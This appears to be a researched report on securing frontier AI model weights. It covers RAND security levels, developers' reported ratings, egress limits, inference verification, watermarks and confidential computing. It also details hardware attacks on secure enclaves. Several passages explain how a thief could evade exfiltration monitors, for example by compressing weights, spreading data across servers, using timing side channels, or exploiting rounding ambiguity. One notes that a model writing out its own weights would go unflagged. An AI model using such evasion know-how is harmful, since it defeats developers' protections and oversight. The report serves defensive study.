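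The draft sorts staff into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the sensitive areas without an escort, and two of them must be present. The company rechecks the top tier every 13 months and the lowest every 18. Applicants fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances.

However, a private employer can't investigate people as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough against a leading intelligence agency. They also list monitoring staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, as an unsettled question. Their draft doesn't yet set the data limits for the enclaves, which are among its most important numbers.

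People who would have to carry out the plan helped with it. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and Google DeepMind's former security chief, Vijay Bolina. The draft cautions that being named doesn't imply endorsement, and contributing didn't commit any of these companies to the standard.

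### Where developers stand

When the levels came out, RAND (2024) recommended seven measures for developers to adopt first, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and setting up insider threat programmes. Developers hadn't widely adopted any of them at the time, though RAND thought each was feasible within a year.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. In the version of its story published in Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not verify the report. That version does not name the two people or say who made the assessments.

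One named expert, Brianna Rosen, supported the rating. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also quotes her as saying that SL3 itself is well below what a company needs against a state like China. It's unclear whether her judgement is independent of the assessments. A rating is an estimate of how well a company would resist an attack, and newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the report, stresses that it is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

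A company rated "just below" SL3 might have missed one minor item on the list, or it might have weak protection against its own staff. In the second case, a criminal gang could steal its models by bribing the right engineer. Press accounts took the rating to mean that the companies can fend off criminals but not states, which is roughly right for a company at SL3 but may not be for one below it.

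#### What Anthropic has admitted

Anthropic's own account points towards the second possibility, at least in part. In its August 2026 risk report, the company conceded that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic also disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in the same document, so the company admitted these gaps while it had a more valuable model to protect.

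This is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little to gain by exaggerating its own weaknesses. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the required level. That claim deserves less trust, because it makes Anthropic look better and Anthropic presumably can't inspect its rivals' defences.

Anthropic has also recommended SL4 for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that version 3.0 of the company's voluntary safety policy recommends this level and says developers should guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. If the December report is correct, Anthropic is about one level short of its own recommendation. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and thezvi argues that it doesn't bind the company to reach SL4,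 even though anything less must be insufficient by the company's own reasoning.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's reply to the December report was more general. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the rating in that reply.

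Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report, reports that OpenAI had begun "information tenting", under which only people assigned to a project may learn about it. Staff working on the model o1, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing it in a shared office. The company also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, and blocked all internet connections it had not specifically approved.

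Some of these measures resemble items from SL4 or SL5, but OpenAI could still be below SL3 because the benchmarks are cumulative. For example, an isolated computer doesn't make up for a missing insider threat programme.

The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show how Google DeepMind compares. Google runs its own data centres and has defended itself against state hackers for many years, which ought to help. But RAND lists Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

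#### Why the rating caused alarm

The report came out the same week that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Still, if the strongest models can solve some of the mathematical problems that encryption depends on, a spy who stole such a model could use it to read other secrets. ProtoThema reports a fear that foreign agencies are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later.

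The discoveries might weaken the security levels too. The benchmarks rely on encryption to protect weights in storage and in transit, and the SL5 draft relies on it for links between sites. We don't know whether any of these protections are affected, because the methods at risk haven't been disclosed.

### Could a model in daily use reach SL5?

In 2024, RAND did not believe that standard products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark calls for keeping weights on an isolated network "except for production use", but production use is the hard part to secure because a commercial model has to serve the public over the internet.

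Banks use hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that hold a secret key and use it on request but never reveal it. RAND recommends developing something similar for AI that would take in a prompt and return an answer while keeping the weights locked inside. Because a frontier model is far larger than a key and runs across many chips at once, the sealed device might have to be the size of a room.

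Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping their network closed to the public, including customers. They argue that as AI takes over research, developers will earn more from using their best models internally than from selling access to them. A developer could then keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell access to a weaker one from an ordinary data centre.

This would work only while the two models were different. If a developer used a model internally for six months and then put it on sale, a spy could target the copy outside the enclave, so the enclave would have protected only a six-month lead. That lead could be very valuable if AI research is moving fast, but much less so than keeping the model out of a rival's hands for good. SL5 may therefore be attainable for a model that a company keeps to itself, but nobody has yet shown how to achieve it for one in daily commercial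 use.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Most of the SL5 spending would be wasted if either claim were true, although in the second case it could still help if the delay and the added risk of exposure made a state choose another target. The case for SL5 depends on the truth lying between these views, which seems likely but is hard to prove because successful state operations rarely become public.

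### How much it would slow research

Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see, and that these steps could slow model development. The one concrete figure comes from Anthropic, which said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and placed strict limits on the computers it uses for development, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account.

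Six weeks is a modest loss of time if it happens only once, but the figure is a poor guide to SL4 or SL5, which would slow work every day. An engineer who can't test an idea next to the model, or who waits for a second person to approve a routine change, loses a little time on each occasion. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about these measures, which would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave. Some thought these limits very useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

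The Task Force replies that a developer can build the secure facility now and apply the strictest rules later. Until then, the developer pays for construction and chips, but its researchers work much as before. This is a good answer to the worry about lost speed, but its weakness is that a company in a close race would have to choose to slow down just as its models were becoming most valuable, when it would least want to.

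That is one reason some people want the government involved. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Free Press Journal reported. A rule that applied to every American developer would remove their fear of falling behind each other, but not their fear of falling behind Chinese developers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government has a duty to secure these companies and that their security shouldn't be a private business decision.

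Anthropic's position is somewhere between the two. It accepts that it needs to invest more, and calls protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together. Companies need some things that only governments have. Rosen mentioned classified assessments of foreign threats. Thiergart and colleagues add that the NSA certifies a stronger class of network encryption device, which only the government and its contractors can get.

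### Grades and real security

RAND acknowledged that a list of required measures like its own can distract a company from the particular dangers it faces, and said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. By December 2026, though, newspapers were reporting the levels as grades.

Security levels are a poor measure of some kinds of security. A company might complete 95% of the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen through one forgotten copy because, as RAND warns, extra effort in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another. RAND's experts also agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones contribute most to security. A manager who wants to reach a higher level may therefore start with the cheapest measures and have no easy way to tell how little they help.

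The experts overwhelmingly agreed on two priorities. One was well-built basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its network. The other was confidential computing, which was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

The best argument for the levels is that they require attempts to break in. A company can't honestly claim SL3 without having paid a skilled outside team to attack it, or SL4 without having tried to steal its own weights. These tests measure how well the security works, so a failed test should count for more than any number of completed checklist items. Without shared levels, each company would go back to judging its security by its own criteria.

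Developers may still end up assessing their own security. Under the SL5 draft, a developer decides which of its models need protection, and its own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems to judge models' capabilities and safeguards. Similar access would let outsiders check a security rating, but each evaluator given access would also be a potential insider threat.

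## Detecting and slowing the transfer of weights out of a data centre

A thief who can read a model's weights still has to get them out of the data centre. Over a network this is harder than stealing passwords or emails, because the weights fill terabytes and the text a model sends to a customer is tiny. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the average chatbot user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Its example model, loosely based on GPT-4, has 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 3.6 terabytes. That is as much data as 120 million such users would receive in a day.

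A popular service can have nearly that many users, so the total amount of data leaving a company is a poor warning sign. The predictability of the traffic is more useful. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the size of the weights. An office network carries video calls, backups and software downloads, any of which could explain a large transfer. A server that runs a language model does one kind of calculation and sends out text, so it should rarely need to send a huge file.

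### Capping the outflow

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network or machine in a given time. The defender puts the weights on machines whose traffic leaves through a few monitored exits, measures how much data customers need from those machines, and sets the cap slightly above that. Equipment at each exit counts the outgoing data and blocks traffic or raises an alarm when the count gets too high. Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender checks that outgoing messages have the expected format. A thief then has to disguise the weights as ordinary replies and send them slowly, which means staying in the network longer and giving the security team more time to notice.

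The defender can tighten the cap on outgoing data without affecting customers by compressing the model's replies before they leave, an idea that Brown and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. But demand for a chatbot varies a lot, so a cap high enough for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity that a thief could use at quieter times.

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale, and level 3 is meant to stop most attackers short of a state that specifically targets the company. The protections included more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. Anthropic considered the egress limits more unusual and called them "preliminary". If someone began moving weights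 out, the unusual use of bandwidth would reveal the transfer, and security systems could block it.

At that point the limits weren't as low as Anthropic wanted. It expected them to fall over time until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already taken over much of its systems. The limits were already helping staff detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to work out what data was leaving the company's internal systems. In a fuller report on the same protections, Anthropic described the limits as experimental and as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

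It is hard to tell how far Anthropic has got since then. The public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, doesn't mention egress limits, though the company removed some details to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The May 2025 announcement didn't give a figure for the cap. Withholding it is reasonable, since a thief who knew the number could stay just under it, but outsiders therefore can't work out how long a theft would take.

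### How long a theft takes

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 1 gigabyte a day without exceeding the cap. The theft would then take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the thief first compresses the weights sixteenfold, the thief has to send only 125 gigabytes, which takes 125 days.

Now suppose that the defender has a 1% chance of noticing on any given day. The thief's chance of staying unseen to the end is

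0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 28% with compression

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000002% without it.

Halving the cap would double the time the theft takes and square the thief's chance of success, reducing it from 28% to about 8%. If the cap stayed the same but the daily chance of detection were 0.1% instead of 1%, the thief would have an 88% chance of getting the compressed copy out and about a 14% chance of completing even the 2,000-day theft.

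By then, though, the model would be very old. If the computing power needed to match a given model keeps halving every eight months, a rival could train an equally good one after 2,000 days with about 1/300 of the computing power used for the original. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a leak this slow may not matter to either side. They also describe the danger of a leak that finishes before anyone can react. If a thief controlled 10,000 servers, each would need to send only a ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 200 megabytes in the example above. Each server could easily stay under its own cap, so the defender also has to monitor the total sent by all of them.

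The calculation assumes that each day brings a new chance of catching the thief, which overstates the likelihood of detection. If the monitoring doesn't cover the part of the network where the thief is working, the thief is no more likely to be caught after a hundred days than after one.

Brown and colleagues use the same reasoning in a more detailed model. Their thief has taken over a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access. The thief also controls a number of customer accounts and hides the weights in the replies sent to them. Hiding data inside something that looks innocent is called steganography. The time in days is

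T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

and the chance of success is (1 − p)ᵀ. Here M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data, and p is the daily chance of detection.

They assume that a thief could control up to 200,000 accounts before the activity became obvious and use up to a tenth of each reply. They set p at 0.1%. The times below use the formula with their highest values for N and s.

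| What the average user receives | Data per user per day | Time to steal the full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 30 MB | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 1.2 GB | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

With text alone, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. The type of output matters even more than compression. Adding half an hour of video a day increases the data per user almost 40,000 times and eliminates the defender's advantage.

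Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically apart from the ones that send finished audio and video to customers, and limiting how much data can pass between them. The language model would pass on only text, so the first row of the table would again apply to a thief on its server. This works when a separate program makes the video, but it wouldn't help if the model the defender most wants to protect produces the images or speech itself.

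The shortest times in the table are unrealistic as forecasts. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, their formula keeps the chance of detection the same however active the thief is, and someone who emptied a server in seven minutes would surely attract more attention than someone who took six months. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the hacked server, which the defender might notice.

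### How small a stolen model can get

AI companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight in fewer bits. They rarely shrink a model below a quarter of its original size, because the compressed model has to answer quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights much more heavily, because the thief can take time to unpack them and then retrain the model to repair the damage.

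Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. The compressed file holds only the lists and a record of which pattern goes where. After unpacking the file, they trained the model further on ordinary text and examples of following instructions.

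They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. (The row labels in their results table are the wrong way round, with "low compression" marking the smallest files.)

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
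| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, still performed well after compression and repair. The repair took a billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01% of what Alibaba originally used to train the model. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6, no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights rather than the repair.

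The paper's headline claim, that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", is stronger than these results support. The 16-fold figure appears to come from the row at 1.15 bits, where the compression is closer to 14-fold. At that size the exam score barely fell, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text (its loss, or average error, rose from 3.28 to 3.69). The larger model did much worse. At 11-fold compression it lost nearly half of its lead over guessing, and at 5-fold the new method did no better than AQLM, an existing method for running models efficiently.

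The larger model had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one got, and a determined thief could do far more. So the result doesn't show that bigger models resist compression. Brown and colleagues suspect that bigger models are easier to compress, because they could shrink the 70-billion-weight Llama-3-70B 160-fold while keeping its weights numerically close to the originals. But they lacked the resources to fully test the compressed Llama models, and a model may still answer badly even when the errors in its weights are small.

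None of these experiments compressed a frontier model, and compression may reduce performance more on the long, multi-step tasks that make such models valuable than on multiple-choice questions. Compression also helps a thief less if the developer already stores the weights in fewer bits. A model stored at 4 bits per weight can shrink only fourfold more before it reaches 1 bit. In the illustrative case, a thief who achieved 7-fold compression instead of 16-fold would need 286 days and have about a 6% chance of going undetected. Defenders shouldn't count on these limits, however, because compression methods will probably improve.

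### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights, one of which makes them harder to compress. Compression works by finding repeated patterns, so they retrained a small Qwen model with a penalty for similarity between the rows of numbers in each layer. This made the model 3% to 10% harder to compress. That would add at most about 13 days to the 125-day theft and reduce the thief's chance of success from 28% to 25%, which hardly seems worth retraining a frontier model for.

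Another defence keeps changing the weights while a thief is copying them. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers. In part of a language model, for example, only the product of two grids of numbers, W_Q and W_K, affects the result. The defender can transform one grid and apply the opposite transformation to the other, and the product stays the same:

W′_Qᵀ W′_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

If the server changes the weights this way every few minutes, pieces of the model stolen at different times no longer fit together. But the product of the weight matrices stays the same, which gives the thief a fixed reference for realigning them. In a test on a single layer, Brown and colleagues recovered working weights with a few dozen steps of training. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence might still make theft more difficult, but they concluded that it isn't enough by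 itself.

Brown and colleagues preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records the time and the server. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can read the message to find out when and where it leaked. Adding the watermark takes a tenth of a second on a single chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, the message could still be read without errors using error correction. But they didn't test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it, and the thief in their compression experiment retrained on about 800 times as many tokens. The developer also needs the stolen weights to read the message, so a watermark is of little use against a government that keeps its copy secret.

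### Checking the model's answers

None of these defences stops a thief from hiding data in the model's replies, which Rinberg and colleagues try to detect. They assume an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and can change any message it sends. An accomplice outside poses as a customer and can choose the prompts, the settings and even the source of randomness.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can in principle reproduce the reply. A thief who hides data in a reply has to change some of the tokens, perhaps by writing "large" for a 1 and "big" for a 0. The altered reply may read naturally and so get past a filter that looks for strange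 text, but it will differ from the reply that the seed should have produced.

In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and checks them against its own copy of the model. The selection must be unpredictable, or a thief could hide the data in replies that won't be checked. To check a reply, the server feeds it into the model together with its prompt, gets the probabilities at every position in one pass, and repeats each random draw with the recorded seed. This typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating a reply does.

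Checking a small sample of outgoing messages can be enough to detect stolen data. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes, or 500 million messages. If 1% of those carried stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 of them a day.

#### Harmless differences between machines

In practice, the same model with the same seed doesn't always give the same reply. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many customers it is serving. Usually this makes no difference. But suppose the software picks "large" if the random number is below 0.40000 and "big" if it is above, and the number is 0.39999. A tiny shift in the probabilities could then change the word.

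Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely it is that ordinary rounding errors, with that seed, could have led to each token. The checker flags a token only if this likelihood is very low, because treating every mismatch as theft would constantly flag honest servers. In their experiments, rounding could have changed which token was chosen in about 2% of cases.

A thief can still hide information at those points. If the checker would accept either of two tokens, choosing between them conveys one bit. If this happens at 2% of positions, the average is 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. The 0.02 figure is idealised because the likelihood estimates are imperfect. For one model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the maximum suspicion score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check whether a doubtful token is among the model's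 most likely choices. A token that must be one of the top eight can convey at most three bits.

#### What the tests found

The method was tested on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being flagged, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

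The false-positive rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the introduction gives it as 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The difference matters because the method judges individual tokens. In an honest reply of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would produce five false flags on average, while a 0.01% rate would produce one in every 20 replies. At either rate, a security team can't investigate every flag, so it has to add them up and look for an excess. Rinberg and colleagues leave open whether to count flags by customer, request or machine, since a thief could spread the data across any of them.

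The 200-fold figure also applies only to a thief who could otherwise fill all the traffic with stolen data. The thief in Brown and colleagues' model already has to disguise the weights and can use only a tenth of each reply. Cutting that share from 10% to 0.5% would slow the theft 20-fold, if the two percentages are comparable. That would still be very useful, because it would lengthen the theft in the illustrative case from 125 days to 2,500, which more than offsets the effect of the compression.

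Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data that a thief could hide in replies to their sample of ordinary conversations, and they expect real thieves to achieve less. The main doubt about this limit is that their attacker can choose the prompts and settings, and could look for ones that make many next words similarly likely. They say that a motivated thief might increase the rate this way, but they didn't measure by how much.

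Anthropic, where one of the paper's co-authors works, has built a related prototype. According to the company's October 2026 roadmap, the prototype now runs on the systems that serve customers and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also signs all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. However, according to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier roadmaps, the purpose is to catch attackers who modify a model after training. A signature shows that nobody changed the text after the server signed it, but a hacked server could hide data in the text before signing it. Whether the prototype would catch this depends on how it checks the answers, which Anthropic hasn't explained.

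### Ways around the monitors

Egress limits and answer checks both apply to network traffic. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude physical theft, though the 125 gigabytes in the illustrative case would fit on a USB stick. They also assume that the thief can't use side channels, such as varying the time between tokens to spell out a message. Checking only the words would not reveal such a message.

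The checker also would not flag a model that wrote out information about its own weights while running normally, because a second run would produce the same text. For the same reason, it would not flag genuine replies that a rival uses to train another model, which the rival can do without the weights.

The most common gap in egress limits is a copy of the weights kept elsewhere, such as on a researcher's machine or with a cloud company that runs the model for its own customers. Anthropic requires these cloud companies to have security equivalent to its own. The measures it names include access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. Inside Anthropic, a thief would look for exceptions to the egress limits, and the company's 2025 report listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as work still to be done.

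## Protecting weights while a model is running

A developer that rents computers from a cloud company has to put its weights on machines that other people control. The developer can encrypt the weights on disk and while they cross a network, so that a thief who copies them without the key gets nothing useful. However, the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and anyone who can read the computer's memory at that point can read the weights.

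Cloud companies divide each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. On an ordinary cloud server, the program that manages them, the hypervisor, can read the memory of every one, including any model weights stored there. A dishonest administrator, or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, could copy the weights while the model is running.

### Keeping the cloud company out

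Confidential computing, which RAND asks for from SL4 upwards, uses the chips to keep the hypervisor out of a protected area called a trusted execution environment. A language model needs two of these environments working together. One is on the server's main processor (CPU), usually from Intel or AMD. The other is on the accelerator (GPU), which does nearly all the arithmetic and is usually from Nvidia. On the CPU, the whole virtual machine runs in encrypted memory, and the hypervisor never has the keys.

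Starting a model this way takes five steps:

1. As the server starts, the hardware records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. In Nvidia's H100, as ACM Queue explains, a component built into the chip anchors this record.
2. The protected virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU.
3. The CPU and GPU each sign a report of their fingerprints, and outsiders can trace the signatures back to the manufacturers. This is attestation.
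4. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of software the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the protected virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival.

The CPU and GPU come from different companies, so a customer would normally have to consult two attestation services. Intel and Nvidia now offer a combined check.

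The cloud company sees only ciphertext in the server's main memory and on the connection to the GPU. Papers disagree about whether the weights are also encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that the chip leaves them unencrypted and blocks unauthorised access instead. Yin and Wang are probably right, because they draw on an earlier analysis of Nvidia's design, while Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and took the security guarantees as given. The difference matters if a thief can bypass the access controls by probing the memory directly.

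### Whom the developer still has to trust

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a hacker run commands inside the protected virtual machine, the hacker can read the weights there, so the developer still needs to monitor outgoing data. A dishonest employee who can approve software for the key server could approve a version that leaks the weights.

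The developer has to trust the chip makers too, and outsiders can check only part of their work. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only one component of Nvidia's system, the kernel module, is open source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the system encrypts the commands a CPU sends to the GPU but leaves some information about how they are queued unencrypted. The paper still calls the system a major step forward.

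A model too large for one GPU runs on several, connected by Nvidia's switches. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang studied, the cloud company runs the software that configures those switches. A customer can confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but attestation doesn't yet cover the switch software or the routes it has set up.

### What it costs in speed

The two papers measured the cost on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips by running the same work with confidential mode on and off.

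| Chip and workload | Source | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| B200, answering requests, well configured | Asad and Grunseid | 1–3% |
| B200, answering requests, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |
| B200, training on eight GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |
| B300, answering requests, before fixes | Yin and Wang | 13–27% |

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates at almost full speed (99.8% in one of Yin and Wang's tests), and the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the CPU to the GPU took about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.45. In their simulation of one step of text generation, which needed about 181 of these instructions, confidential mode increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance so that the GPU could replay it from a single instruction, the step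 took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.6 with it.

Yin and Wang traced their loss to a similar cause. Software for serving language models saves time by overlapping many small transfers, but confidential mode makes them run one at a time. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed, and a 30-line patch recovered up to 92% when the server was busy. The patch would reduce a 25% loss to about 2%, so the two papers' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. However, Yin and Wang ran each test only once and lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the 92% result.

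The slowdown is worse on faster chips, because communication delays take up a larger share of a shorter job. With the same type of serving software, Yin and Wang lost about 10% of performance on a slower Blackwell chip and 26% on the B300. But *EnclaveX* (2026), a test on Nvidia's H200, found that the relative slowdown shrank as the inputs and the number of requests processed together grew, because the GPU spent more of its time calculating. An average slowdown can also understate how many machines a company needs. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when confidential mode was on.

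For a developer that can tune its own software, the 1–3% loss when a model answers customers is small. The loss is larger in training because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted updates. If the 10–13% loss held at the scale of GPT-4's reported $78 million training run, it would add roughly $10 million. Neither Blackwell paper measured a model spread across several servers. Both teams also have a commercial reason to prefer low figures, because Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which makes software for confidential computing.

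### Attacks with a soldering iron

In autumn 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham showed that someone who can open a server may be able to defeat these protections with a small circuit board. The board they built cost less than €50. It sits between the processor and its memory and alters the signals between them, which gave the researchers access to protected memory. The attack, called Battering RAM, worked on both Intel and AMD servers. One of the universities warned that maintenance staff or a government could use it without leaving a trace.

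Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Four weeks later, another team published TEE.fail, which works on DDR4's successor, DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. An earlier estimate for this sort of attack was $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a hostile cloud operator would already have.

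TEE.fail only monitors the traffic between processor and memory. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same location always produces the same ciphertext. This lets an observer recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Intel accepted this weakness when it redesigned its protection to cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues say Intel can't fix it on existing chips with an update.

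In the most serious result, the researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for any computer. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another machine as their own and ran GPU work without protection. If a developer's key server checks only the signatures, a thief could buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to get the key server to release the decryption key for the model's weights. The thief would also need an encrypted copy of the weights, but would never have to enter the developer's data centre.

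#### The vendors' answer

AMD said it planned no fix for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), because physical attacks are outside its published threat model. Intel took the same position on Battering RAM and noted that it had published these limits in 2021. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks that redirect memory. Intel kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the later attack.

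The vendors' position is consistent, but it does not meet the needs of many customers. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, while many applications use confidential computing so that nobody has to trust the operator. A developer that uses it to protect weights from a cloud company's staff is still exposed to any staff who can open the servers. AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced updates against a different attack that also needed physical access.

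One partial remedy is for the key server to release keys only to a list of approved CPUs that the developer knows are in secure buildings. Such a list is hard to keep for cryptocurrency networks that let anyone join, but a frontier developer works with a few large data centres and could plausibly do it. The list would stop a thief who forges reports at home, but the developer would still need guards, locked racks and inspections to prevent somebody from fitting a listening device to an approved server.

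Some recent attacks don't require physical access to the server. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud company uses the motherboard's start-up software to read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. AMD treats that software as untrusted in its threat model, so it can't dismiss the attack as out of scope.

### A box that never gives up the weights

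Gekker and colleagues argue that even the best confidential-computing systems depend on dozens of components, and that a break in any one of them could expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would run the model and return only answers. RAND recommended a similar device in 2024.

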